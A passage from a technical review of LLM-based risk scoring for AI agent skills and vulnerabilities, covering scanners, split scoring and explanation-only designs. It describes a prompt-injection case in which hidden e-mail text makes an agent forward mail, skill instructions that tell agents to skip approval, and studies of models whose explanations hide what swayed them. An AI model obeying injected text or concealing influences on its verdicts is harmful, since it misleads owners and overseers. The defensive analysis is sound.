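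Holzbauer and colleagues then took skills that both Cisco's scanner and a GPT-5.3-based scanner had flagged, and had a language model compare 2,887 of them with the software projects they came from. Only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. The check cost about one cent per skill, so a marketplace could afford to run it regularly.

This result is compatible with the audit, in which 39% of skills had a real problem, because the two studies tested for different things. Holzbauer and colleagues checked whether the surrounding project looked malicious, while Xiong and Zhang's reviewers judged whether the skill itself deserved human attention. If an honest author published a skill that sends confidential mail without approval, it would pass the first test but fail the second. The second test is usually more relevant to a risk score, because a careless skill can do as much harm as a hostile one.

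The 0.52% may also be too low. The model read at most 200 lines of the skill's instructions and the project's introduction, plus parts of up to three other files. An attacker could write a convincing project around a malicious skill. Two researchers checked 18 of the projects and judged all of them harmless, but a sample that small could easily miss a problem that affects a few per cent of projects.

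### Asking the model a more precise question

A model-based scanner can miss a problem because nobody asked the model to look for it. Sanko and Tian tested this in October 2026 with instructions that loosen human oversight, such as those telling an agent to proceed without asking the user or to skip a safety check. Most are conveniences rather than attacks, but they matter to a risk score. In AIVSS, for example, an agent's Autonomy value depends on whether a human approves its actions.

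The test used 400 short passages from skills, mostly single sentences, bullet points or lines of code. All of them contained a phrase about oversight, and 61 actually loosened it. Sanko labelled the passages, with Claude Opus 5.5 as an independent second coder, and settled the disagreements. Sanko and Tian ran two scanners, Cisco's and SkillSpector, first with their rules alone and then with GPT-5.4 added. Finally they gave GPT-5.4 their own written definitions, which turn on three questions:

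1. Does the passage concern human control over the agent?
2. Does it tell the agent to do something, or only describe an option?
3. Does it leave the human with more control or less?

They summarised the results with *F1*, a single figure that combines precision and sensitivity and is high only if both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity ÷ (precision + sensitivity)

| Method | Precision | Sensitivity | F1 |
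|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, rules only | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Cisco with GPT-5.4 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| SkillSpector, rules only | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| SkillSpector with GPT-5.4 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| Flag from either scanner with GPT-5.4 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.4 with the precise questions | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.65 |

Adding the model raised the sensitivity of both scanners, and the precise questions raised F1 from 0.36 to 0.65 with the same model. Most of the F1 gain came from fewer false alarms. The two scanners together found 31 of the 61 passages with about 110 flags, while the precise questions found 37 with about 52. The confidence intervals for sensitivity overlap, so the increase from 31 to 37 could be due to chance.

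Many of the scanners' false alarms were on safeguards. With GPT-5.4, 23% of the two scanners' flags were on passages that *tighten* oversight, compared with 4% of those from the precise questions. One SkillSpector rule flags the instruction "do not auto-approve" as well as its opposite. If an assessor fed such flags into a score, adding a safeguard could make a skill look more dangerous.

The comparison is unfair to the scanners in one respect, because they were built to find attacks but Sanko and Tian graded them against the same definitions that GPT-5.4 received. The low scores are therefore little evidence of how well the scanners find malicious skills. But they show that an assessor who cares about oversight has to ask about it explicitly, because a general search for danger will not reliably cover it.

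The sensitivity of 0.61 also applies only to passages that contain one of the 36 patterns. Sanko and Tian used these patterns to reduce 1.5 million skills to 1.37 million passages, which GPT-5.4 could have checked for $1,000 to $1,500. A company that used the same rule-based filter to save money would miss any relevant instructions that the patterns didn't match. If the patterns match 32% of the relevant instructions and the model recognises 61% of those, the whole process finds only about 20%.

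### When software cannot read the model's answer

A model's correct answer is useless if the software that receives it cannot read it. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports such a failure in its own benchmark. Part of the benchmark tests whether a scanner can tell, before an agent runs, which of the agent's capabilities go beyond what its task requires. For instance, an e-mail agent that only sorts messages does not need permission to delete them. The test covers 1,187 agent configurations and compares Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with simple rules that match words in the task to words in the capabilities.

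At first the model seemed to do no better than the rules, with an F1 of 0.659 against 0.654. The model had answered for every configuration, but the software accepted an answer only if each capability's name exactly matched the one in the configuration. Five answers failed this test. Three involved names with a stray space, one had a spelling mistake that the model had corrected, and in one the model had shortened a name to one that could refer to two capabilities. The software discarded these answers entirely and recorded that the model had found nothing.

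One of the five concerned a tool server with 622 capabilities, 337 of them unnecessary according to the benchmark's labels. Discarding that answer added 337 missed detections to the model's record. Zhao and colleagues now treat an unreadable answer as an abstention and leave the configuration out of that model's results. This raised the model's sensitivity from 0.741 to 0.839 and its F1 to 0.695. On the 1,182 configurations that both methods judged, the rules had an F1 of 0.648, and the model's lead is larger than chance would explain.

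This kind of error understates a model's ability in a benchmark, but in a working scanner it makes a dangerous skill look safe. An attacker who knew of the defect could give a tool a name that models often miscopy. Missing results from other scanners pose the same danger. Koc and colleagues counted 1,580 skills without a VirusTotal result as unflagged. That does little harm in a study of overlap, but a release gate that did the same would let unexamined skills through. A safer design records such a skill as "not assessed" and holds it until a second attempt or a person gives a verdict.

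Abstentions also matter, because a scanner can look better by failing to judge the hardest cases. The server with 622 capabilities held 11.7% of all the unnecessary capabilities in the benchmark, so leaving it out changes what the score measures. Zhao and colleagues therefore report how many configurations each method judged and compare methods only on those they share.

Their benchmark also shows how the source of the labels can distort a comparison between rules and models. Two other models labelled 661 configurations, and a capability counted as unnecessary only if both flagged it. When Zhao and colleagues scored those two models against these labels, the models reached F1 scores of 0.82 and 0.96, while Llama, which had no part in the labelling, reached 0.70 on the same configurations. Part of the gap is automatic, because neither labeller could miss a capability that both had to flag.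 Rules can also benefit from a flawed dataset. In one of the six sources, the builders had always listed the necessary tool first, so a rule that flagged everything after the first item found all 510 unnecessary capabilities with no false alarms. The same rule did badly on sources with a different order.

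## Letting a model choose the factor values while a formula computes the score

Language models find problems that fixed patterns miss, but they are poor at scoring them consistently. In split scoring, the model only chooses the factor values, and a formula computes the score from them. The formula cannot correct a wrong value, so most of the design work is deciding what the model reads and which answers it may give.

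### The steps between a report and a score

A careful version of split scoring for the e-mail agent has five steps:

1. Sort the evidence into fields that separate what a test showed from what somebody claims and from what nobody has established.
2. Ask the model one question per factor, with the definition and the permitted values. For Persistence, the question is whether the agent has a memory and how long it lasts, and the permitted values are 0, 0.5 and 1.
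3. Let the model answer "undetermined" and name the missing fact.
4. Have a program check that every answer is a permitted one, and repeat the question or call a person if it is not.
5. Let code compute both the score and the severity band.

The wording of the second step needs care. *Automating Cyber Risk Assessment With Public LLMs* (Unal and Celiktas, 2026) describes a split-scoring system for general cyber risk that the two built at Isik University in Istanbul. In an early version, they put rules such as choosing High when context is missing into the description of the output format, and the models invented threats that justified the required answer. Unal and Celiktas reduced the problem by limiting the format description to plain definitions and moving the rules to the main instructions.

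The fourth step is necessary because models sometimes return invalid values even when the prompt lists the valid ones. In a sample of 2,000 answers, Dixit and colleagues found 11 that had the right format but an invalid factor value. Some, for instance, left out Scope or rated the harm to availability Critical on a scale that stops at High. A program that replaced such an answer with None would make the flaw look harmless.

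### Errors that the formula removes

In October 2026, Dixit and colleagues measured what the formula adds by comparing scores that a system produced directly with scores that code computed from the system's factor values. They used 36,325 software flaws from 2024. Their language model was Phi-3.5-mini, a small one from Microsoft that runs on an ordinary computer. They first tested the unmodified model on a random sample of 2,000 flaws. Then they trained it for two and a half hours on about 40,000 flaws from 2022 and 2023 and tested it on the full set. They also tested older word-counting methods.

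| System | Band accuracy, stated | Band accuracy, computed | Average score error, stated | Average score error, computed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini, untrained (2,000 flaws) | 20.8% | 43.5% | 1.58 | 2.08 |
| Word counts with regression | 67.1% | 67.1% | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Word counts with decision trees | 66.9% | 64.0% | 0.98 | 1.03 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, trained | 69.9% | 69.9% | 0.85 | 0.85 |

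The untrained model's score matched the one computed from its own vector in only 3.4% of cases, and its band matched its own score in 37.0%. It rated 62.4% of the flaws Critical, when only 13.3% were, and rated just nine Medium. Computing the band from the vector more than doubled the accuracy, to 43.5%, but this was still worse than rating every flaw Medium, which would have been right for 47.5% of the sample.

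The average score error rose because the model's vectors often produced scores further from the truth than the ones it had written beside them. The computed bands cover only 1,787 of the 2,000 flaws. Invalid answers explain fewer than 20 of the missing 213, so most of the others probably had vectors with no harm, which score zero. The published bands suggest a true average score of about 7, so this many zeros could account for most of the increase.

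Applying the official formula in code does remove arithmetic errors. In an example from Feng and colleagues, two large models chose the most severe value for every factor, which gives a score of 10.0, but both stated a score of 9.8. DeepSeek-R1 relied on a figure that it attributed to an official calculator, and LLaMA 3.1 invented a numerical weight for Scope.

The formula cannot detect a misreading, however, because it receives only the values. One flaw in Dixit and colleagues' test affects RoboDK, a program for controlling robots. According to its description, opening a certain project file may corrupt memory and crash the program. The NVD rates the flaw 3.3 (Low). The trained model chose High for all three kinds of harm, probably because flaws of this type are often severe, and the formula correctly turned those values into 7.8 (High).

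After training, the model's score matched its vector in 99.8% of cases, so computing the score with the formula changed almost nothing. The training answers listed the factor values before the score, and the model learned to produce a score that followed from them. That agreement shows only that the arithmetic is correct, and all eight values were right for only 48.8% of the flaws. The model also still exaggerated severity. It rated 7,568 flaws Critical, compared with 4,800 in the NVD, and fewer than half of its Critical ratings were right.

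For about 21% of the flaws, the trained model reached the right band even though it got at least one factor value wrong. These errors matter only if somebody reuses the vector, for example to work out which repair would lower the score.

The model had the most trouble with the privileges an attacker needs, which was the wrong factor in 38% of the cases where exactly one was wrong. One description mentioned a "malicious user" and a "remote administrative service". The NVD inferred that the attacker needs high privileges and gave 7.2, while the model inferred none and gave 9.8. Dixit and colleagues consider the model's reading reasonable given how little the description says. Band accuracy was 61.7% for the shortest quarter of descriptions and 73.9% for the longest. Some short descriptions name only a product and a type of weakness, so the model has to rely on what is usual for similar flaws.

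### Reports with separate fields

Feng and colleagues tried to improve what the model reads. They designed a set of fields for bug reports to counter the three misreadings that raise scores, which concern possible harm, Scope and missing facts. For the e-mail agent, the fields might look like this:

| Field | Factors it informs | E-mail agent |
|---|---|---|
| Affected component and the authority it runs under | Scope | The agent, under the company's mail account |
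| Entry point and who controls the input | Attack vector, privileges | Incoming mail, which anyone can send |
| Conditions for the attack | Complexity, privileges, user interaction | The agent sends mail without approval |
| Capability the attacker gains | Harm | Can make the agent forward mail |
| Effect that the test showed | Harm | The agent forwarded one marked message |
| Consequences that the reporter claims | None | "Every client file could leak" |
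| Facts not established | Any | Whether the agent's notes survive a session |
| Summary of behaviour, without attack code | None directly | The agent sent mail that nobody had requested |

The claim about client files stays in the record, but the model must not score it. Leaving out the attack code also makes the report less dangerous if it leaks.

Feng and colleagues tried the fields on four reports. A model that had not seen the published scores filled in the fields. Claude Opus 5.5 then scored each report with and without them, as did the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, which had no tools. Opus's score fell from 6.1 to 4.2 for the report about changing an e-mail address without a password, and from 9.1 to 7.5 and from 9.8 to 7.8 for two others.

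Lower scores are not always more accurate, and the published scores do not settle which version was better:

| Report | Original text | Separate fields | Huntr | NVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-mail change without a password | 6.1 | 4.2 | 8.1 | 3.5 |
| Code injection | 9.8 | 7.8 | 9.4 | 9.8 |

In the first case, the fields brought the score closer to the NVD's but further from Huntr's. In the second, they moved it further from both. Part of this disagreement is about the policy for handling details missing from a report. The code-injection report did not identify the caller of the vulnerable function. The NVD assumed that an attacker could reach the function over the network, while Opus treated the caller as local.

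The field values also depend on who fills them in. An earlier version for the password flaw added that the reporter had *not* claimed an account takeover, and that statement lowered the score by 1.8 points, to 2.4. On a report about overwriting files, Haiku went too far in the other direction, giving 4.0 because the test had only created a file, although the flaw could do more. Four reports are too few to establish an average effect, and no human reporter has yet tried to fill in the fields. The trial does make errors easier to locate, because each drop in Opus's score can be traced to a particular field.

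### When the evidence leaves a factor open

The evidence shows that the e-mail agent keeps notes on past correspondence. Suppose nobody has checked whether the notes survive the end of a session. The persistence factor is 1 if they do and 0.5 if they do not. With partial mitigation, OWASP's AIVSS formula gives 7.1 (High) when persistence is 1 and 6.9 (Medium) when it is 0.5.

A model that has to choose a value will guess when the evidence is ambiguous, and the owner will see one exact score with no sign of doubt. Unal and Celiktas make the guess predictable by telling the model to choose the more severe value in such cases. Under that policy the e-mail agent always scores 7.1. This is defensible where a missed danger would be very harmful, but four ambiguous factors could together raise the score by 0.64 points.

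Reporting both results costs almost nothing, since the formula can run twice. If several factors are open, code needs only the lowest and highest permitted values of each, because a higher factor value never lowers an AIVSS score. The two results also show whether the missing fact matters:

| Protection | Persistence 0.5 | Persistence 1 | Could change the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| None or weak | 8.3 (High) | 8.5 (High) | No |
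| Partial | 6.9 (Medium) | 7.1 (High) | Yes |
| Strong | 5.6 (Medium) | 5.7 (Medium) | No |

A release gate cannot act on a rating of "Medium or High", so the owner needs a written rule for these cases, such as treating the finding as High until somebody checks it.

An administrator could settle the question by ending a session, starting a new one and checking whether the notes are still there. This takes a few minutes, but nobody could do it for every open factor. In the four-report trial, the prompt allowed "undetermined", and Haiku used it for 26 of the 32 factor values when it read the separate fields, compared with 10 when it read the original text. It is therefore sensible to compute both results first and involve a person only if the results fall in different bands. Feng and colleagues similarly recommend that the tool report the alternatives under a stated policy, and send a High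 or Critical finding to a person if it depends on missing information, a changed Scope or a chain of consequences.

### Attack tests inside the formula

Some formulas take the success rate of test attacks as an input. Promptfoo's *Risk Scoring* describes one from a tool that tests AI applications with simulated attacks. For attacks of moderate difficulty, it works out as:

score = impact + (1.5 + 2.5 × success rate) + (0.8 + 0.2 × success rate)

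Impact ranges from 1 to 4 and depends on the type of weakness. The first bracket is zero if no attack succeeds. Simpler attacks score higher and harder ones lower. Prompt injection has an impact of 3, so ten test attacks on the e-mail agent could give these results:

| Successful attacks out of ten | Score | Band |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.8 | Low |
| 1 | 5.6 | Medium |
| 6 | 6.9 | Medium |
| 7 | 7.2 | High |

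Code can decide whether an attack succeeded if the test looks for a marked message in an outside mailbox. Deciding whether an answer is biased or harmful takes judgement, and testers often leave that to a language model. The score then depends on the model's judgement, even though the formula's published terms refer only to a success rate. A grader that wrongly counts one in ten failed attacks as a success would, on average, raise a fully resistant agent's score from 3.8 to 5.6.

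Chance also affects the score. If seven out of ten attacks succeed, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 90%, which corresponds to scores from 6.4 to 7.7. Running more attacks would narrow that range but would not correct any bias in the grader.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *RiskRubric Scoring Methodology* (2026) also builds its scores from impact, likelihood and attack success rates. The Alliance will govern the method while partner organisations run their own scanners. Two partners could apply the same formula to the same agent and get different scores if they grade attacks differently. To compare the scores, a buyer would need each grader's sensitivity and specificity on attacks that people have also judged.

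Promptfoo's page also shows why code should assign the band. One of its worked examples has a score of 5.65 and the label High, although the page's table puts that score in Medium.

### Close agreement with ten experts

The best results for split scoring come from Unal and Celiktas, who tested their system on 15 scenarios. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both old models by late 2026, chose values for 31 factors, and code computed the scores. Ten experienced analysts assessed the same scenarios. The models' scores correlated at 0.97 and 0.94 with the analysts' median scores and differed from them by an average of 0.60 and 0.66 points on a ten-point scale. The models took under four seconds per case, compared with about six minutes for the analysts.

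This agreement is weak evidence that the scores are valid, because the analysts did not give their own view of the risk. They used the same factors, definitions and weights as the models, so any flaw in the formula affected both sets of scores equally. The study does show that a model can apply written definitions much as trained people do, which is useful evidence for the second step of split scoring.

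The weights themselves rest on less expert judgement than they appear to. Unal and Celiktas asked 101 security professionals to rank the factors by importance, then converted each rank into a weight. For the factor ranked *k* out of *M*, the weight is:

weight = (1/*k* + 1/(*k* + 1) + … + 1/*M*) ÷ *M*

With 12 impact factors, the top one gets a weight of 0.259, the next 0.175 and the last 0.007. The professionals decided only the order, so the top factor would get 37 times the weight of the last even if they had thought the two almost equally important.

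The choice of scenarios also raised the correlations. Twelve recreate well-known incidents, such as the ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, whose consequences the models may have known from training. The other three describe the same flaw on very different machines, from a disconnected computer for drafting kitchen menus to a gateway in a power network. A few such extremes produce a high correlation even if individual scores are inaccurate. For the kitchen computer, GPT-4o's score was 2.8 and Gemini's was 5.4, which would be Low and Medium on the CVSS scale.

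Unal and Celiktas also gave the models rules for special cases, such as machines with no network connection. Without these rules, both models gave scores of around 8.6 to a disconnected server and to a scanner's false alarm. With them, the scores fell to between 3.6 and 5.4. But on the 15 main scenarios, the rules increased the average difference between the models' scores and the analysts' from 0.40 to 0.61 for GPT-4o and from 0.49 to 0.65 for Gemini. Unal and Celiktas accept the larger difference in exchange for a consistent policy.

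The rules are described as deterministic, but they were part of the prompt, so the models still had to interpret them. Code could apply some of these rules more reliably. For example, the model could report whether the machine has a network connection, and a program would exclude network attacks if it has none.

### When the assessed party supplies the evidence

The assessed party can sway a model through the text it supplies, and a fixed formula offers little protection against this. Unal and Celiktas rely partly on a minimum score, but the two minimum values they calculate guarantee only about 0.3 out of 10.

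The design should therefore not let a model's answer alone lower a score. Code can read facts such as the agent's permissions from the running system. Where a value depends on reading text, a person can confirm any answer that would move the finding into a lower band.

*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a system with a one-way rule of this kind. The system, which is separate from Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, checks an agent's actions before they run. A set of 170 rules gives the first verdict. If the rules do not block the action, a language model gives a second verdict, and code keeps the more severe of the two. A misled model could still miss a harmful action, but it could not make the rules' verdict less severe. If the model is unavailable or its answer is unreadable, the action goes to a person for review.

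Yang tested the combination on 300 actions, of which 129 deserved a block, 38 a warning and 133 neither:

| Method | Correct verdicts | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 95.0% | 5.4% | 2.3% |
| Model | 82.3% | 2.3% | 7.5% |
| Rules and model | 88.0% | 0.8% | 9.0% |

Adding the model cut the missed dangerous actions from seven to one and raised the false alarms from three to twelve. The number of correct verdicts fell by 21. The extra false alarms can explain only nine of these, so at least twelve of the new errors must concern the 38 actions that deserved only a warning. This is a predictable drawback of the one-way rule, which lets the model turn a warning into a block but never the reverse. The comparison also favours the rules, because Yang developed them on these test cases and set the labels. For an agent that can delete a company's records,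 catching six more dangerous actions would probably justify the extra interruptions.

People can misstate the fields as well. Feng and colleagues point out that with separate fields, a reporter who is paid more for severe flaws can pick out exactly which value to exaggerate. Owners who want to pass a release gate have an incentive to understate the risk. If the owner of the e-mail agent entered strong protection where only partial protection exists, the score would fall from 7.1 to 5.7. Before accepting the value, an assessor can ask to see the validation that OWASP requires for strong protection.

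## Confining the model to explaining a finished score

In an explanation-only design, rules choose the factor values and compute the score before the model is involved, so a misreading by the model cannot change the score. The model's explanation still matters, since many people will read it and skip the calculation.

### From a stored score to a published explanation

For the e-mail agent, the design could work like this:

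1. The rule engine computes the score of 7.1 and stores it with the score trace.
2. Code works out what the score would be after a few possible changes, such as better logging, and adds the results to the trace.
3. The model receives a copy of the trace but has no write access to the stored score.
4. The prompt names the reader. The agent's owner needs to know what could happen and what to do about it, while a developer needs to know how to repeat the test.
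5. Code compares every number, severity band and rule reference in the model's text with the trace.
6. If the text fails, the reader gets a fixed template filled in with values from the trace.

ONUS, an open-source security scanner for websites, follows part of this sequence. According to *Where the LLM Stops* (Yadav, 2026), eight scanning modules collect findings, and a fixed scorer with rules for 73 types of finding applies the CVSS 3.1 formula. After scoring, a small language model on the operator's computer writes the descriptions and repair advice. Every number in the final report comes from the scorer. If the model does not respond, ONUS uses rule-based text instead and notes this in the report, and the scores stay the same.

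Yadav mentions no check on what the model writes. In the published example, the computed result is 4 out of 100, or Low Risk, but the model's summary describes "a moderate security posture". A reader could easily take that for a different rating.

A template would avoid such slips, but a list of factor values means little to most owners. In *A Two-Stage LLM Framework for Accessible and Verified XAI Explanations* (2026), Mermigkis, Metaxakis and colleagues had language models explain the technical output of several explanation methods. By a standard readability formula, the raw output required about 22 years of schooling to read, and the most readable model's version about 13. In *NEURON* (2026), a paper on explaining clinical predictions, written explanations scored 0.807 on criteria meant to reflect human needs, compared with 0.558 for the raw figures.

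### Why a trace is better evidence than a model's own account

The main argument for the design is that the trace records what produced the score. Anyone can rerun the arithmetic and get 7.1, or change one factor value and see the effect. The model's explanation may still be wrong, but a reader can find the mistake by comparing it with the trace. When a model sets the score itself, the only account of its judgement is text from the same model, which may leave out what influenced the score.

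Researchers test for such omissions by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that the user favours answer B. If the model then switches to B, a faithful account of its reasoning should mention the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 publicly downloadable reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. Young also cites earlier results of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

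A keyword count found acknowledgements of the hints in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers, which are the text users normally see. Keywords are a crude measure, but an owner who read only the final answers would probably have missed most of the hints' influence.

When models act as judges, their explanations can also omit what influenced their choices. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, asked six models to choose the better of two texts and explain why. They attached false labels, such as a date of 1950 to one text and 2025 to the other, then swapped them. For creative writing, swapping the dates shifted Claude 3 Haiku's choices by 71 percentage points, yet none of its explanations mentioned them. For factual answers, GPT-4o's choices shifted by 30 points, also with no mention of the dates. Qwen3-235B's choices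 on factual answers still shifted by 32 points, even though 57% of its explanations mentioned the dates.

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) also found, in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, that misleading labels affected model judges' verdicts and explanations. The effect was much smaller when a judge first had to write notes citing the source text and then score from those notes without editing them, which offers a partial remedy for systems in which a model has to judge.

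Models do not reliably describe how they weigh information either. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025), a study of financial data, the effects that Gemma-2-9B reported for different inputs agreed with the measured effects only 50.0% of the time. Asking for reasons raised this to 57.2%. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes a more encouraging experiment, in which researchers trained models to make choices using random weights that the training data never stated. The weights the models reported correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with those that drove their choices. These reports were far more accurate than guesses, but not accurate enough to audit a single score.

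Even a complete record of a model's reasoning may not show which part mattered. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) restarted models many times from each step of their solutions to mathematics problems, to measure how each step changed the chance of reaching the same answer. In one solution, two remarks about looking for an error read almost alike, but one had no effect on that chance and the other raised it from about 52% to 94%. Other models that read the solutions were poor at picking out the important steps, especially when the final answer was correct.

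None of these experiments involved security scores, and many of the models are old by late 2026. The experiments still give an owner good reason not to treat a model's explanation for a High rating as a record of what caused it. The same doubts apply to the factor values in a trace if a language model chose them, as in split scoring.

### How accurately models put computed results into words

A language model that explains a finished score is given the reasons for it, but can still misreport them. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) measured how often this happens. They trained statistical models to make decisions such as refusing a loan or assigning a student to remedial classes. For 400 unfavourable decisions, they used SHAP to estimate how much each input had raised or lowered the model's prediction. Five language models then received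 the three most important inputs for each decision and explained it to the person affected.

| Model | Input values correct | Direction of effect correct | Order of importance correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

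Four of the five models stated the predicted probability correctly in every explanation, and the fifth, Ministral, made mistakes on only one of the four datasets. Checking the probability alone would therefore have passed almost every explanation, including those that reversed the causes.

In 86% of the direction errors, the model presented something in the person's favour as a reason for the unfavourable decision. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements plausible falsehoods. For example, GPT-4o-mini applied the general assumption that longer experience shows commitment, so in 37 of 39 cases it described one to five years of work experience as counting against an employee, although the calculation had counted it in the employee's favour. The two small models made this error with more than half of the favourable inputs, compared with 3% for Claude.

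AIVSS makes direction errors less likely because none of its ten factors can lower a score. Its trace is also exact, whereas SHAP only estimates what influenced a prediction. However, a model could still give a factor too much weight or attribute the score to something that isn't in the formula.

Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, examined one faulty explanation. An applicant with an income of $92,000 asked to borrow $92,000, and their system calculated a 94% chance of default. A small language model, Phi-2, correctly described the risk as high but attributed it to the applicant's age, income and reason for borrowing, all of which had lowered the calculated risk. It did not mention the size of the loan, by far the largest cause of the high score. The prompt had stated whether these factors raised or lowered the risk, so the case shows that a careful prompt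 is not enough to prevent such errors, though one case cannot show how often they happen.

The explaining model should also receive only the information that the rules used. In the student data, the prompt gave each student's health but stated that the decision had ignored it. Even so, labelling a student's health as bad raised the share of GPT-4o-mini's explanations that mentioned health from 2% to 44%. Details such as the name of the team that built the e-mail agent could enter a model's explanation in the same way.

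### A sound explanation and a misleading one

A sound explanation of the 7.1 for the e-mail agent's owner might read:

> The finding scores 7.1 (High). In a test, hidden text in an incoming message made the agent forward mail to an outside address. The flaw itself scores 6.0. The agent's abilities raise this to 8.5, and four of them count in full: it sends mail without approval, acts on the content of messages, may treat identical messages differently and keeps notes on past correspondence. The mail filter gives partial protection and lowers the score to 7.1, but nobody has tested it against a determined attacker. Logging the agent's reasons would lower the score to 6.9 (Medium) but would not stop the attack.

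A misleading explanation can use equally accurate numbers:

> The finding scores 7.1 (High), and the flaw itself scores 6.0. In practice this is a minor problem, caused mainly by the mailbox's weak password. Tightening the mail filter will lower the score to 5.7 (Medium).

Every number and band here matches the trace, including the 5.7, which the formula gives for strong protection. But the text calls a High finding minor and mentions a password that isn't in the trace. Nobody knows whether a tighter filter would count as strong protection until someone validates it, as AIVSS requires. An owner who believed this text might change the password, adjust the filter and leave the agent free to forward mail to strangers.

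Code can catch some of these faults, but a person has to judge the rest:

| Fault | What code can check | What needs a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number or band | Whether each one appears in the trace | Whether a correct number describes the right thing |
| Playing down the risk | Words that contradict the band, such as "minor" | Reassurance in other words, such as "this can wait" |
| Invented cause | Whether each cause refers to an entry in the trace | Whether that entry supports the sentence |
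| Missing main cause | Whether the text names the largest contributors | Whether it gives them enough emphasis |
| Promise about a repair | Whether the new score matches a computed result | Whether the repair would work |

Pratama and Tseng recommend three such checks. The text may name only causes from the list given to the model, it must say correctly whether each one raised or lowered the score, and it must include the largest one. If a text fails, they would use a fixed template instead. The first check would reject the mention of the weak password.

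Software has to turn ordinary prose into data before it can apply these checks. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026), a language model extracts the value, direction and importance that the text gives for each input, and the system compares these with the original figures. Extraction adds errors. Van den Bulck and colleagues checked 100 extractions from a similar method by hand and found 94 completely correct. A simpler option is to require the explaining model to attach a reference to each sentence, so that code can look up the cited entry directly.

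A second model can look for faults that fixed checks miss, but the choice of model matters a great deal. In Mermigkis and colleagues' experiment, people found faults in 22% to 41% of the explanations, depending on which model wrote them. The best writer, gpt-oss 20B, produced 209 faulty texts and 731 sound ones. Two other models then checked them:

| Checking model | Faulty texts rejected (of 209) | Sound texts rejected (of 731) |
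|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 182 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 9 | 23 |

These counts come from the paper's results table, although the paper's prose gives a lower figure, 164, for the faulty texts that Qwen3 blocked. In the table, 27 of the 740 texts that Qwen3 accepted (3.6%) were faulty. DeepSeek-R1 was almost useless as a check.

Mermigkis and colleagues also returned rejected texts to the writing model with feedback, for up to ten attempts. With most pairs of models, 63 of 65 faulty texts eventually passed. But the checking model alone decided whether a text passed, so some rewrites may have hidden the fault from it rather than fixed it. Allowing one or two attempts and then using the template is safer.

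Attackers can also try to influence the explanation. The hidden text in an e-mail might include an instruction for any model that reads it to describe the finding as harmless. The score would stay at 7.1, but the owner might ignore the finding. To reduce this danger, code can leave the raw message out of the model's copy of the trace and include only a short description of what the test showed.

### The Slips rubric for judging explanations

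An explanation can pass every factual check and still be of little use. Slips, an open-source system that detects attacks in network traffic, has a rubric for judging how well models explain security incidents. As Stratosphere IPS's *LLM-as-Judge Rubric for Slips IDS Risk Evaluation* sets out, a language model gives each explanation six scores from 1 to 10:

| Part | Dimension | What earns a high score |
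|---|---|---|
| Cause | Evidence | Specific events, such as network addresses and counts |
| Cause | Specificity | The particular attack behaviour, not just "malicious activity" |
| Cause | Alternatives | Weighing innocent explanations against the evidence |
| Risk | Calibration | A risk level in proportion to the evidence |
| Risk | Actions | Concrete steps in order of priority |
| Risk | Business impact | Consequences that follow from the observed behaviour |

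The judge sees the explanations in random order and without the names of the models that wrote them. The dimension that scores whether an explanation considers alternatives is especially useful because it counteracts the tendency to give only one convincing account. For example, a computer that contacts many others may be running a legitimate monitoring tool.

The sample output in Stratosphere IPS's *Network Event Cause & Risk Analysis Dataset for Slips IDS* shows that the model in the Slips workflow chooses the risk level itself. The calibration score therefore measures the quality of a decision that an explanation-only design would leave to rules. For the e-mail agent, code could simply check that the text gives the band as High.

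A more serious weakness is that the rubric rewards specific evidence but has no separate step to check that each detail is true. If a model invented a network address and the judge did not notice, the address could raise the evidence score. The rubric also adds up its six scores, so good advice can offset points lost for stating a false cause.

An average can also hide an inaccurate explanation. Novack's *Why “The AI Explained It” Isn't Good Enough* proposes a scorecard that rates explanations from 1 to 5 on five criteria. The first is whether the explanation reflects how the model really made its decision. An explanation that scored 1 on this and 5 on everything else would still average 4.2. An explanation should have to be factually accurate before anyone grades its other qualities.

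Models have not done particularly well on the rubric. Stratosphere IPS's *Risk Fine-Tuned Model* (2026) gives results for 67 incidents, with Qwen 3.5 as the judge. GPT-4o averaged 15.33 out of 30 for cause and 11.99 for risk. A much smaller model that the project trained for the task averaged 15.58 for cause and 10.27 for risk. The lower risk scores are only weak evidence for leaving the risk level to rules, because they also cover recommended actions and business impact.

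### Giving the model a way to object

A clear explanation can make an unreliable score more convincing. The ONUS example that scored 4 out of 100 was a scan of a practice website that its owners had deliberately made vulnerable. According to the list of findings, the port scan found nothing or timed out, and another module could not reach the site. The scan probably tested very little, which would explain the low score, but the model's summary reads like an ordinary assessment and contains no warning about this. The scorer had followed its rules correctly, and the design gave the model no separate way to report that the result looked wrong.

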